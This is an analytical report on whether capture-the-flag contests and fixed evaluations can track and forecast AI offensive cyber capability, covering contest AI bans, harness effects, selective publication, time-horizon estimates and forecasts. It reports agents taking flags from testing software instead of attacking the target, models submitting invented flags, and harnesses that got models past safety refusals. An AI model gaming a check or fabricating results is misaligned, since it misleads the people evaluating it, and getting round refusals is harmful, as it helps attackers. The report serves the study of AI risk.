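*The CTF scene is dead* argues that capture-the-flag rankings now reflect automation and spending on models as well as security skill. According to the essay, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 it became trivial to start one agent per challenge, let them all run for an hour and then work only on the challenges they hadn't solved, and teams that refused to do this were slower.

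Some players compare AI to chess programs, which have long beaten every human, and yet chess has survived. The essay points out that chess players train with these programs but may not use them during a game. AI still can't solve everything at elite finals such as DEF CON, as other players note and the essay accepts. But teams reach those finals through easier qualifiers, and the essay argues that if agents can solve the qualifiers, fewer skilled people will get to the challenges that AI can't do.

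Debono, who organises and plays in contests, agrees that the rankings in puzzle contests increasingly measure how much computing a team can afford. Apvrille (2026), in *CTFs and AI*, doubts that many players pay to win. Apvrille helps to run Ph0wn, a contest where fewer than 30% of those who returned a feedback form had a paid AI account. The responses also suggest that using AI well takes skill. On one challenge, one team reported that AI had solved it automatically, while three said it hadn't helped at all.

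In the same survey, 80% of respondents had no objection to AI. That shows they accept it, but not that the scoreboard measures their own ability. Anyone who had given up on contests because of AI would not have been there to answer. Apvrille also observes that players publicly play down their use of AI, while visitors to a contest see it on every screen.

The campus study has better evidence because it recorded both hacking knowledge and experience with AI. The highest scorers generally had plenty of both. Of the participants with little hacking knowledge, 64% of those with a lot of AI experience achieved medium or high scores, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved one challenge or none. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with groups of only 11 and 13 people. They suggest that contest scores now reflect both hacking skill and skill at using AI, and that skill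 at using AI can partly replace hacking skill.

The critics are therefore right that an open online scoreboard is no longer a baseline for unaided people. It may still be a reasonable baseline for people using whatever tools they like, as real attackers do, but those tools improve every few months, and the baseline changes as they do.

The dispute continues. Hack The Box, which sells contests and training, took the other side in *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead* (2026). The security company TrustedSec discussed the question again in late October in a podcast, *Three Flags and a Funeral*.

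### Bans, separate tracks and on-site finals

LakeCTF, run by students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, adopted one of the strictest bans. *The no-LLM policy* forbids every use of generative AI, including code completion, except for translation software. The organisers say they won't enforce the ban. Players use their own computers and could run a model without anyone knowing. The organisers say that the rules against sharing flags have always depended on trust too.

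The final took place on site in May 2026, with 80 players in ten teams. Scores ranged from 657 to 1,843 points (EPFL, 2026), so the contest clearly separated the teams. Luca Di Bartolomeo, one of LakeCTF's founders, said that players enjoyed seeing the differences in skill between teams. The scores also reflected skills other than hacking, because teams earned some flags by playing arcade games and fishing a plastic duck out of a paddling pool.

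RITSEC tried to enforce its ban online. The organisers wrote some challenges that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but an AI almost no time, and asked suspiciously fast teams to explain their solutions. Most disqualifications, however, were for submitting fake flags, which language models sometimes invent when they can't find the real one. About twenty teams appealed and one succeeded, which is some evidence that false accusations were rare, although the organisers were judging their own decisions. A careful cheat could avoid detection by checking each flag, waiting before submitting it and learning how the solution worked. The organiser isn't sure the same methods will still work in six months.

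Separate tracks rely on removing the incentive to cheat. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they made little use of AI and ranked those teams on a scoreboard with no prizes. UMassCTF (2026) offered the same challenges in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one, which had no prizes and depended on players' honour. Neither arrangement can detect a team that lies. The Old Fashioned division also allowed chatbots for questions, scripts and debugging, so its results aren't a baseline for people without AI.

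Teams choose their own division, so comparing the two scoreboards wouldn't isolate the effect of AI even if everyone were honest. If the best players prefer to work without agents, the AI side will be weaker. At UMassCTF, Old Fashioned teams could also submit their flags in the regular division to earn CTFtime points, so the regular scoreboard may contain both kinds of team.

Organisers have the most control when everyone is in the same room. HFCTF was held only on site and had separate AI and No-AI scoreboards, according to Hackfest's *HFCTF 2026* (2026). But Apvrille points out that players can get around a blocked network with a mobile connection, and that monitoring screens works only while someone is looking. Organisers can supply laptops without internet access, but these cost money and players prefer their own set-ups. In Apvrille's experience, challenges on offline equipment work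 well, though they limit what organisers can ask players to do.

On-site finals are also small and selective. LakeCTF's ten finalists came from the academic bracket of an earlier qualifier (CTFtime, 2026). Such a final can measure fairly cleanly how excellent students perform without AI, but it provides little evidence about ordinary attackers. A better baseline would require inviting a broader range of people and supervising them in person, which costs much more than adding an agent to an existing online contest.

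Other organisers allow AI and try to identify its role. Xi and colleagues classify each submission as human-led, autonomous or a mixture, and require logs to check each entrant's claim. This works when entrants admit to using AI, but no log can prove that an entrant didn't use it.

OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for new formats, and Debono wants scoring that compares how well solutions perform instead of counting solves. In his trial, teams took apart a shooting game and built cheats and automated players to beat one another. A contest like this is less likely to end with every team getting the maximum score, because a team can always try to outperform its opponents. It would rank people with their AI tools, so it could track what they can do together but not how an AI compares with people working alone.

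## Do the AI entrants show what the best systems can do?

An AI's score in a contest reflects a particular model, harness, budget and amount of human effort. Capturing a flag shows that this combination can do it, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with a better harness or a bigger budget. The score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and it may be far below what the best system could achieve.

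Scores may not give even a lower bound on ability, because a scoreboard would also count flags that agents got without attacking the target. In *Watching Agents Work* (2026), Koyalwar of the security company ProjectDiscovery tested general-purpose models on 60 websites built as targets and read the records of what they did. On six of the sites, anyone could get the flag without an attack, in one case by making an ordinary purchase. Several agents took flags from the testing software instead of the target.

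### One model in several harnesses

The Stanford penetration test shows how much a harness can matter. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same university network in several harnesses. In ARTEMIS, which splits the work among sub-agents, it scored 53.2 points and beat five of the ten professionals. It scored 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex, beating two, and 19.4 in CyAgent, beating none. In two other harnesses it found nothing. Each figure comes from a single run, and one of the five professionals it beat in ARTEMIS was only 0.2 points behind. Still, someone who saw only the CyAgent result would have concluded that GPT-5 could not compete with a professional.

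An older case is InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 practice challenges from picoCTF. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) dropped 15 tasks that no agent could solve in their set-up and ran GPT-4o on the other 85. It solved 30% in the original harness with one attempt at each task and 50% with ten. In their improved harness, it solved 92% with up to five attempts. The fairest comparison is therefore between 50% and 92%, which is a very large gain, though smaller than the usual account suggests. Petrov and Volkov describe a rise from 40% to 92% for GPT-4o after five weeks of elicitation, but the 40% belongs to an older model, GPT-4.

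Turtayev and colleagues made simple improvements: they let the model see everything it had done so far, gave it more turns, installed the tools it kept trying to use and had it reason before each command. In the original harness, GPT-4 had scored 47%, well above the newer GPT-4o, so a trend line through those scores would have suggested that AI was getting worse at hacking.

Some of the 92% may come from memorized answers. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks were easy. They suspect that the models' training data included part of the benchmark.

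InterCode-CTF was already being called saturated in December 2024. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government testers from the UK, the EU and Australia still used it alongside Cybench, but to study how changes to an agent's prompts and tools affect its score. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, reported in November that solve rates on Cybench and two similar benchmarks were often above 80%. Harder tests are also beaten quickly. Kovacs reported in December that the UK institute's most difficult cyber range was beaten in its first round of testing.

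It is less clear how much harnesses matter for newer models. On a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). But *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), which compared three harnesses with two models on 50 coding tasks, found gaps of at most eight percentage points in success. Efficiency varied more, with some combinations using 40 times as much text per solved task as others. In a contest with a fixed budget, a less efficient agent would run out sooner and score lower.

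*Cochise* (2026), which presents a harness for penetration testing, suggests that the benefit of elaborate harnesses may be temporary, because later models could learn to organise long tasks themselves. If so, scores will depend less on an entrant's engineering skill and more on access to the newest model.

### The argument for open prizes

Petrov and Volkov propose crowdsourced elicitation, in which many teams compete for prizes to get the best performance from AI. They argue that a single evaluator is limited by its own assumptions, and cite results on a Meta security benchmark as evidence. AI originally succeeded at 5% of one type of task and 24% of another, and Google's Project Zero then raised those rates to 100% and 76% by modifying the agent.

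Many teams are more likely than a single evaluator to find a strong set-up, because only one of them has to succeed. If the evaluator and each team had the same independent 20% chance, at least one of ten teams would succeed 89% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, since teams often use the same models and learn the same tricks from one another.

Palisade's own contests give this argument mixed support. At AI vs. Humans, one agent took about 500 hours to build and another took 17, yet both solved 19 of the 20 challenges, as did Palisade's off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code. No outside team solved more, but the contest was too easy to show whether the longer development time had produced a better agent.

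Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for crowdsourcing. CAI, the one outside team, solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent, so relying on Palisade's agents alone would have badly understated what AI could do. However, Palisade's harness couldn't handle external machines, and a second in-house team might have fixed that without a prize.

The prizes also paid for very little of the work. CAI won $750 as the best AI team at AI vs. Humans, or $1.50 per hour of development, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. Its makers sell security AI and presumably would have built it anyway. The contest gave them a reason to show it in public, which is useful to an evaluator, but this incentive only works on teams that already have a system.

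### Who accepted the invitation

Palisade kept a record of its recruitment for AI vs. Humans:

| Type of team | Invited | Accepted | Came without an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups in offensive AI | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier AI laboratories | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Petrov and Volkov had expected the startups to be keen to take part, because a good result would let them advertise that their agent beat a certain percentage of humans. Most didn't reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that some had specific customers and no need to prove themselves in public, and that others preferred to build a reputation in other ways, such as bug bounty rankings. The only startup to take part was CAI's maker, which had contacted Palisade first.

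The laboratory that accepted was evidently Anthropic, since the result of an entry called FCT matches the result Anthropic reports for Claude. Palisade names agents for only two of the three individuals. The third may be the AI team missing from Palisade's results.

NeuroGrid drew far more entrants eight months later, with 156 registered AI teams according to Help Net Security. Its $50,000 top prize probably helped, but agents had also become easier to build, and NeuroGrid allowed human supervision. CAI won the AI side with 41 of the 45 flags, and the fifth-placed team captured 38. The close finish could mean that the leading teams had got nearly all they could out of the available models, or that they shared the same blind spots.

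### Systems that stay off the scoreboard

However large the prize, people can only enter models they can use, and ordinary contest entrants could not use Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.4-Cyber. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in May 2026 on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected users. A newer version was the first model to complete both of the cyber ranges AISI had at the time. It solved the harder range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, its security model, to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

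A model can also refuse to hack. Koyalwar wanted to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked the work, even after a verification process for security researchers. The newest and most capable models were therefore the hardest for an independent researcher to measure. But refusals depend partly on the harness. In the Stanford study, two existing harnesses got only refusals, while ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and got none. A criminal who keeps trying different harnesses may get further than a contest entrant who stops at the first refusal.

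Entrants who can't use the best closed models may turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Cost keeps out some people who do have access. AISI paid about $15 per task on a set of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved every time. At that price, the 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans would have cost about $300, a large sum for a hobbyist with a small chance of winning $750. A company could easily afford that, and much longer runs too. AISI found that recent models would probably do better on its cyber ranges if given more than the 100 million tokens (units of text) it allowed them.

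Finally, the owner of a strong system may see no benefit in entering. A poor result could embarrass an established company. A criminal group or an intelligence agency has an even better reason to stay away, because a public result could reveal what its agent can do. An early warning indicator is meant to give notice of such systems, but they are among the least likely to appear in a contest.

### Choosing contests and announcing wins

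So far, the missing entrants make AI look weaker than it is, but companies can make it look stronger by choosing which contests to enter and which results to publish. Tenzai, for example, picked the six platforms on which it reported a top-1% ranking.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who built CAI, present five contests from 2025 under the heading "Five CTF Dominations". They don't say how they chose the five or whether CAI entered any others. They do report final ranks alongside the better early ones, including CAI's 859th place at Cyber Apocalypse. If a company published only its best result, readers would not learn about weaker ones like this.

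If a company enters an agent in several contests and advertises only the best result, luck alone can produce an impressive record. Suppose the agent's percentile in each contest were completely random, equally likely to fall anywhere from the bottom to the top. In a single contest, it would beat half the field on average. The best of four results would beat 80% of the field on average, and the best of nine would beat 90%. Real results are much less random than this, but advertising only the best one still overstates how well the agent usually does.

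Anthropic was more open about its seven entries in 2025, including two expert contests in which Claude solved nothing. But it had entered Claude quietly and published the results afterwards, so it could have stayed silent if they had been embarrassing. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), based on an exclusive preview from Anthropic, led with Claude outperforming nearly all its human competitors in basic contests and did not mention the expert contests in its opening.

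Allowing many attempts can also inflate a result. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticise AI developers for publishing security test results without the harness, the amount of text their models used or the cost. They point out that some challenges in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took up to 30 attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge at least once in 30 tries about 96% of the time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues make CAI and compete with these developers, but their complaint is reasonable. A score from 30 attempts per challenge is weak evidence of how the same model would do in a contest if its owner could pay for only one or two.

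### How these biases change a trend line

If contest entrants were always six months behind the best systems, and progress were steady, a trend line through their results would be too low but rise at the right rate. Any warning based on it would come six months late.

A changing delay also distorts the slope. Based on the midpoints of AISI's ranges, open-weight models went from about 8 months behind the frontier to about 5.5. If that happened over one year, entrants using those models would have made 14.5 months' worth of progress in 12 months, and their trend line would be about a fifth steeper than the frontier's.

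A growing delay would have the opposite effect, making AI's progress look slower than it was. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found a similar pattern in academic research, using published evaluations of language models from 2022 to 2026. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one publicly available at the time, and the gap grew each year. The main estimate relies on guesses about when many of the tests took place, and the gap was about a third as large among papers that gave a date.

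When developers restrict access to a model, steady progress can show up in contest results as a flat line followed by a jump. The jump comes when outsiders get access, which may be months after the capability first existed. Better harnesses also cause jumps without any change to the model, as happened with GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF. These jumps still matter for early warning because attackers can use better harnesses too.

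If companies always published the same fraction of their results, selective publication would mainly raise the line. If that fraction changes, it can also create a rising trend even if the agents don't improve. In the example of the random agent, if the owner entered nine contests one year instead of four, the best result would go from the 80th to the 90th percentile. When a company stops doing well, it may also stop announcing results, so the line ends when it should have fallen.

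The two biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Measuring a trend and finding the limit of what AI can do require different tests. AISI deliberately uses a simple harness and a fixed token limit for its trend estimates, which understates what models can do but keeps the results comparable. In open contests, the harness and token limit vary, and the strongest systems may not enter.

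The safest way to use contest results is to treat the best verified autonomous performance to date as a minimum for what AI can do. A selectively published win still counts if the challenges were sound and the organisers confirm how the agent achieved it. A poor placing, or a year without a good one, is only weak evidence that AI can't do better. Organisers could reduce publication bias by requiring developers to register before the event and publishing every AI result, but the results would still omit systems whose owners never register.

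## Can contest results support a forecast?

A forecast needs a measure that is comparable from year to year, and contest ranks are not. The most popular substitute is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes humans. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in 2025 for software engineering. Contests look like a good place to apply it to hacking, because organisers can record how long each challenge takes thousands of people.

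### From solving times to a horizon

The method uses the two-parameter model that Ho and colleagues applied to benchmarks, in which success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, multiplied by a slope. METR's addition was to use the logarithm of human solving time as the difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

A base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so a two-hour task is one step harder than a one-hour task. When the human time equals the horizon, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the probability is 50%.

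Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7. Its chance of success is 67% on a 30-minute task, 80% on a 15-minute task and 33% on a two-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If the slope were 0.35, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be only about four minutes.

Researchers record which tasks the AI solved, then estimate the horizon and slope that best fit those results. The estimate needs both successes and failures. Claude solved 19 of 20 tasks at AI vs. Humans, which gives little more than a minimum for its horizon, and none at PlaidCTF, which gives little more than a maximum.

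The time humans take to solve challenges could in principle link contests that share no challenges or entrants, but only if organisers measure it in the same way and the people they time are comparable.

### One hour at Cyber Apocalypse

Petrov and Volkov applied the method to Cyber Apocalypse and estimated a 50% horizon of about one hour. They used Hack The Box's definition of human time, which measures from when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or starts its target machine to when the participant submits the flag. The human time for each challenge is the median of these times.

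The median solving time leaves out people who never submit a flag, which can make an AI's horizon look too short, especially when the challenges are hard. In an invented example, nearly everyone solves challenge A, with a median of 30 minutes, while only the best 5% solve challenge B, with a median of two hours. If an AI solves A and fails B, its estimated horizon from the recorded times is about an hour, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. But an ordinary player might have needed 20 hours for B, which would put the midpoint at more than three hours.

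Recorded times also include time when people sleep, eat or work on something else. A player who opens a challenge at 11 p.m. and solves it after breakfast may have a recorded time of ten hours for one hour of work, which makes the horizon look too long. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

The estimate also depends on whose times are used. Petrov and Volkov describe the result as an hour of effort for a median participant, but their main graph uses the top 1% of human teams. An hour for those teams could be several hours for an ordinary player. Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation with different shares of the top teams and got results of a similar order of magnitude. This supports the rough size of the estimate, but the estimate could still be several times too high or too low. If horizons double every five months, a fourfold error equals ten months of progress.

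The AI evidence was also limited, since it came from only two teams, and the better one, CAI, ran for just three hours. The estimate is a reasonable first measure of what AI entrants could do in March 2025, but one contest can't show how fast the horizon was growing.

### Why another estimate was six minutes

A few months later, Sean Peters, a software engineer who paid for the tests himself, found much shorter horizons in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). He ran models from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro on five sets of tasks. The best model had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months.

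The models he tested included newer ones than any available to Palisade's entrants in March, so progress can't explain why his figure was a tenth of theirs. The two estimates differed in almost everything else:

| | Petrov and Volkov | Peters |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 62 challenges from one contest | 552 tasks, of which 190 were contest challenges |
| Human times | Median among those who solved the challenge | Fastest team for 40 tasks, mostly estimates for the rest |
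| AI attempts | Contest entries, the best of which ran for three hours | One attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls on contest challenges |
| 50% horizon | About one hour | Six minutes |

The human times are probably the largest cause. For Cybench's 40 challenges, which come from professional-level contests, Peters used the time at which the first team submitted a solution. If the fastest team takes six minutes and the median solver takes an hour, an AI that solves the challenge gets credit for six minutes under his method and an hour under a method that uses the median. Peters also used these times as reference points for estimating times for the other contest challenges, with help from an AI model. When a reader raised the problem, he agreed that it could explain much of why his horizons were so short.

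The limits on attempts support the same conclusion. An agent that needed 30 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) failed however well it was doing. CAI had a more elaborate harness and no such cap on its actions. Luck also mattered because agents had only one attempt per task. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3, which Peters attributes mainly to chance.

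The effect of the task choice is harder to judge. About two thirds of Peters's tasks were short exercises with computer commands, which help to fit the curve for old models but are little use for measuring hour-long work. His contest challenges were old, and he thinks many were almost certainly in the models' training data, which should have lengthened the horizon he measured. He caught models searching the web for published solutions before he restricted their access. Peters suggests that hacking may also suit AI less than programming does, because one wrong step can ruin an attack without useful feedback. That might explain why his result differs from METR's for software, but not why it differs from Petrov and Volkov's, since they also tested hacking.

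In a later note, Peters defends horizons as easy to understand, because a policymaker knows what a six-minute task is. But a policymaker in 2025 could have heard either six minutes or an hour, and would have needed to ask whose completion times the figure was based on. If horizons double every five months, that tenfold difference equals about 17 months of progress. A forecast of when AI will manage a day-long attack could be wrong by that much even if the estimated pace of progress were exactly right.

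### Series built on fixed tasks

Running old and new models on the same tasks has a further advantage. If the human times are all too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the doubling time is still correct.

Peters's project grew into Lyptus Research, a non-profit that has produced one such series. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about three hours. Jack Clark notes in *Import AI 452*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that the two models were above both trend lines.

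Using paid experts is a clear improvement on AI-assisted guesses. Lyptus Research's advertisement for the study, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered professionals tasks matched to their skills. But the series does not independently confirm Peters's five-month figure, because Peters says Lyptus was founded as a result of his own research grants.

Joining his two studies into one trend would be a serious mistake. It would show a 31-fold rise, from six minutes to 3.1 hours, in the roughly eight months between their newest models, or a doubling every seven weeks. Lyptus's own recent trend implies growth of about 2.6-fold over eight months, so most of the apparent rise came from changes to the tasks, human times and budgets. A trend drawn through different contests could have the same error at every point.

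The UK institute AISI has a separate series on tasks such as reverse engineering and attacks on web applications. It reports an 80% horizon, which is stricter than the 50% horizon Lyptus uses. It timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, measured from late 2024.

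A small difference in doubling time becomes a large difference in growth, because growth over a year is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold | 5.5-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | 19-fold |
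| Peters, mid-2025 | 5 months | 5.3-fold | 28-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |

The growth rate affects how long defenders have to prepare. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Reaching eight hours would take almost five doublings, or 39 months at AISI's slower rate and 23 months at its faster one. A hospital planning on the slower rate would expect to have until the end of 2028, but at the faster rate it would have until August 2027.

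Both dates were far too late. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The calculation starts from too low a point, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day, and six tasks is a small sample. Even so, AISI found both new models well above its eight-month and 4.7-month trends. It did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warned against treating its fitted curve as a prediction.

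By then AISI's tests, like the easier contests, had become too easy to measure the strongest models. The longest task takes a human expert about 12 hours, so a model that solves nearly everything could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. The estimate of the doubling time before Mythos Preview is more reliable. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks.

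AISI's July 2026 update used 70 tasks from the same suite to compare open-weight and closed models, and gave no new doubling time. Evidence since then, such as the defeat of AISI's hardest cyber range, points to continued progress but doesn't measure its rate. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the leading models' progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

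### How much the token budget matters

The horizon also depends on the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on a task. In Lyptus's study, raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens per task increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. On Lyptus's recent trend, an increase of that size would otherwise take ten months.

Some of the gain may come from retrying failed tasks. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, describes the larger budget as a re-run of the tasks that the model had failed, so those tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens. If the two attempts were independent and the slope were 0.7, as in the worked example, a second attempt alone would lengthen the horizon 2.4-fold, compared with the 3.4-fold rise that Lyptus found. The effect of retrying was probably smaller, because a model tends to fail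 the same task for the same reason, which means the attempts aren't independent. Giving every task a fresh attempt at ten million tokens would show how much of the gain came from the extra tokens.

AISI's work on simulated networks also suggests that the computing budget has a real effect on performance. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by about the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

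AISI caps its horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon. The choice of cap matters less for comparisons between models. When AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens in its July tests, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model.

Contests rarely set a budget, so entrants are limited only by the deadline and what they are willing to pay. If they spend five times as much next year, their horizon could rise a great deal without any improvement in the model. Attackers can spend more too, so the rise would still matter, but a forecaster would need to know that spending had caused it, because spending can jump in a week, while better models take months to develop.

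### What contests can add

The main advantage of contests is that they provide many human solving times. Lyptus had ten experts, and AISI has only a few human times for its six longest tasks, which are now the most important tasks. In Cyber Apocalypse, thousands of teams solved at least one challenge.

Organisers could make these times much better by recording unsuccessful attempts. A team that gives up on a challenge after six hours has shown that it needs more than six hours. Medical researchers routinely use such incomplete records to estimate survival times, and the same statistical methods would reduce the bias from counting only solvers. Organisers would also need to log when people were actually working, and to keep the records. Peters had hoped to collect submission times from old contest websites, but most of the pages were missing or inaccessible.

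Contests also supply new challenges, but many of the top teams now use agents, so the human times no longer reflect human work alone. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) reports a "compression", apparently of solving times, at all four difficulty levels since language models arrived, ranging from 27% on challenges rated Hard to 67% on those rated Insane.

If AI cuts the time humans need for a challenge by 67%, a three-hour challenge becomes a one-hour challenge. An agent that can only just solve it then appears to have a horizon of one hour instead of three, although it is as capable as before. If horizons double every five months, this would understate progress by about eight months.

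Contest organisers can use old challenges, which have human solving times from before AI assistance but whose solutions models may have seen, or new ones, which people may be using AI to solve. Having supervised people solve unpublished challenges without AI would avoid both problems, but the cost would be closer to that of Lyptus's study than to that of an open contest.

Contests are also poor at measuring very long tasks. A 48-hour event can't include a challenge that takes a skilled team a week, so it will stop distinguishing between the best agents just as their horizons become most worrying. Even a well-measured horizon on contest challenges has to be converted into a horizon for real attacks. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, tried to do this for the scenario *AI 2027* by linking Cybench scores to a "hacking horizon", allowing for contest challenges being much easier than the average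 real hacking task. He measured human time by a top professional team of five. An hour on his scale can therefore represent five hours of work, so his figures also can't be compared directly with the other estimates.

It is hard to produce a forecast from contest data, so they are most useful for checking a series built on fixed tasks. Suppose such a series implies that, in a new contest, an agent should solve about half of the challenges that take unaided people three hours. If it solves almost none, the fixed tasks may have leaked or may be unusually easy for AI. If it solves nearly all of them, the series may underestimate progress.

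### Asking forecasters

Another approach is to ask people to predict results directly. In the best-documented attempt, the AI Digest's survey for 2025, 421 people predicted the best Cybench score at the end of the year. The starting score was 35%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median prediction was 62% and the result was 82%.

This was a large miss by people who expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast was much closer on three of the survey's four other benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on some respondents' explanations. Some relied on a general sense that the challenges were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear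 of scrutiny. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that its staff did particularly well on this question compared with other forecasters.

Respondents to the same survey estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium during 2025. The median estimate was 60%, and OpenAI did raise the rating.

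The latest estimate on the Metaculus question *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* is 82.6%, which is almost exactly right. But only nine people made forecasts, and they may have updated them after laboratories published their scores.

The closest precedents for an AI winning a live contest are in programming. In Metaculus' *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, 485 forecasters put the probability at 0.8%, and the question resolved as no. In Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), about the yearly programming olympiad for school students, 42 forecasters gave a median date of 28 November 2025. The question resolved as 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier and outside the range they gave a 50% chance.

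The olympiad takes place in the summer, so no AI could have won a medal there in February. The resolution presumably counted a medal-level score on past problems. Such a score may be good evidence of ability, but anyone who predicted the first win at a live event was forecasting a different event.

### When the wording decides the answer

The number of attempts allowed can alone decide how a question resolves. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* counts the best of up to ten attempts at each task, because human teams can usually submit more than one answer. Suppose an agent always solves 20 of Cybench's 40 tasks, has a 20% chance on each attempt at another ten, and never solves the rest. It would score 55% on average with one attempt per task and 72% with ten. A question on whether AI would pass 62% could therefore resolve differently for the same agent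 depending on the attempt limit.

The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Peters notes that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench on the first attempt. If a subset left out four of the 40 tasks and the model would have failed all four, a score of 82% would fall to 74% on the full set. That would still be well above the survey's median forecast, but the difference could change who wins a bet on a narrow range of scores. Manifold's rules also allow adjusting or disqualifying a score if there is evidence that training data substantially inflated it, which leaves room for judgement.

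Some forecasting questions depend on what becomes public. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) opened on 9 December 2024 and covered reports before 2025, a window of about three weeks. A break-in that the victim kept secret would not have counted. Forecasters gave it 5%, and it resolved as no. Given the short window and the reliance on public reports, the low probability is weak evidence of what AI could do.

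The question "Will an AI win the DEF CON final by 2028?" would have all of these weaknesses and others. It could resolve as yes because a human team credits its agents with the win, or because the strongest teams stay away. It could resolve as no because the organisers refuse AI entrants, however capable the agents are. A better question would name the format, require an agent to work without human help, limit spending and require the organisers to confirm the result from the agent's logs. It would be void if the organisers didn't admit an AI. The agent would also have to beat a stated score on archived challenges, so that the question couldn't resolve as yes just because the field was weak.

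## Have contests given earlier notice than other measures?

Even an indicator too rough for forecasting could have given early notice, and the record since March 2025 is long enough to check whether contests did. Contests have a clear advantage in speed because their results become public within hours, while other evidence can take months to appear. RAND, a research organisation, finished a trial of AI-assisted hacking in January 2026 and published it on 28 May. A month later, its follow-up showed that newer AI had overtaken the main result.

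The main alternative to contests is a fixed evaluation, in which testers give successive models the same tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a set of tasks that the company keeps private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers tests that the institute has made steadily harder since 2023. These tests now include simulated company networks, and two of the networks, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, appear below. The table gives the date when each performance or attack happened, which is often well before reports of it were published.

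| Date | Contests | Fixed evaluations | Model releases | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
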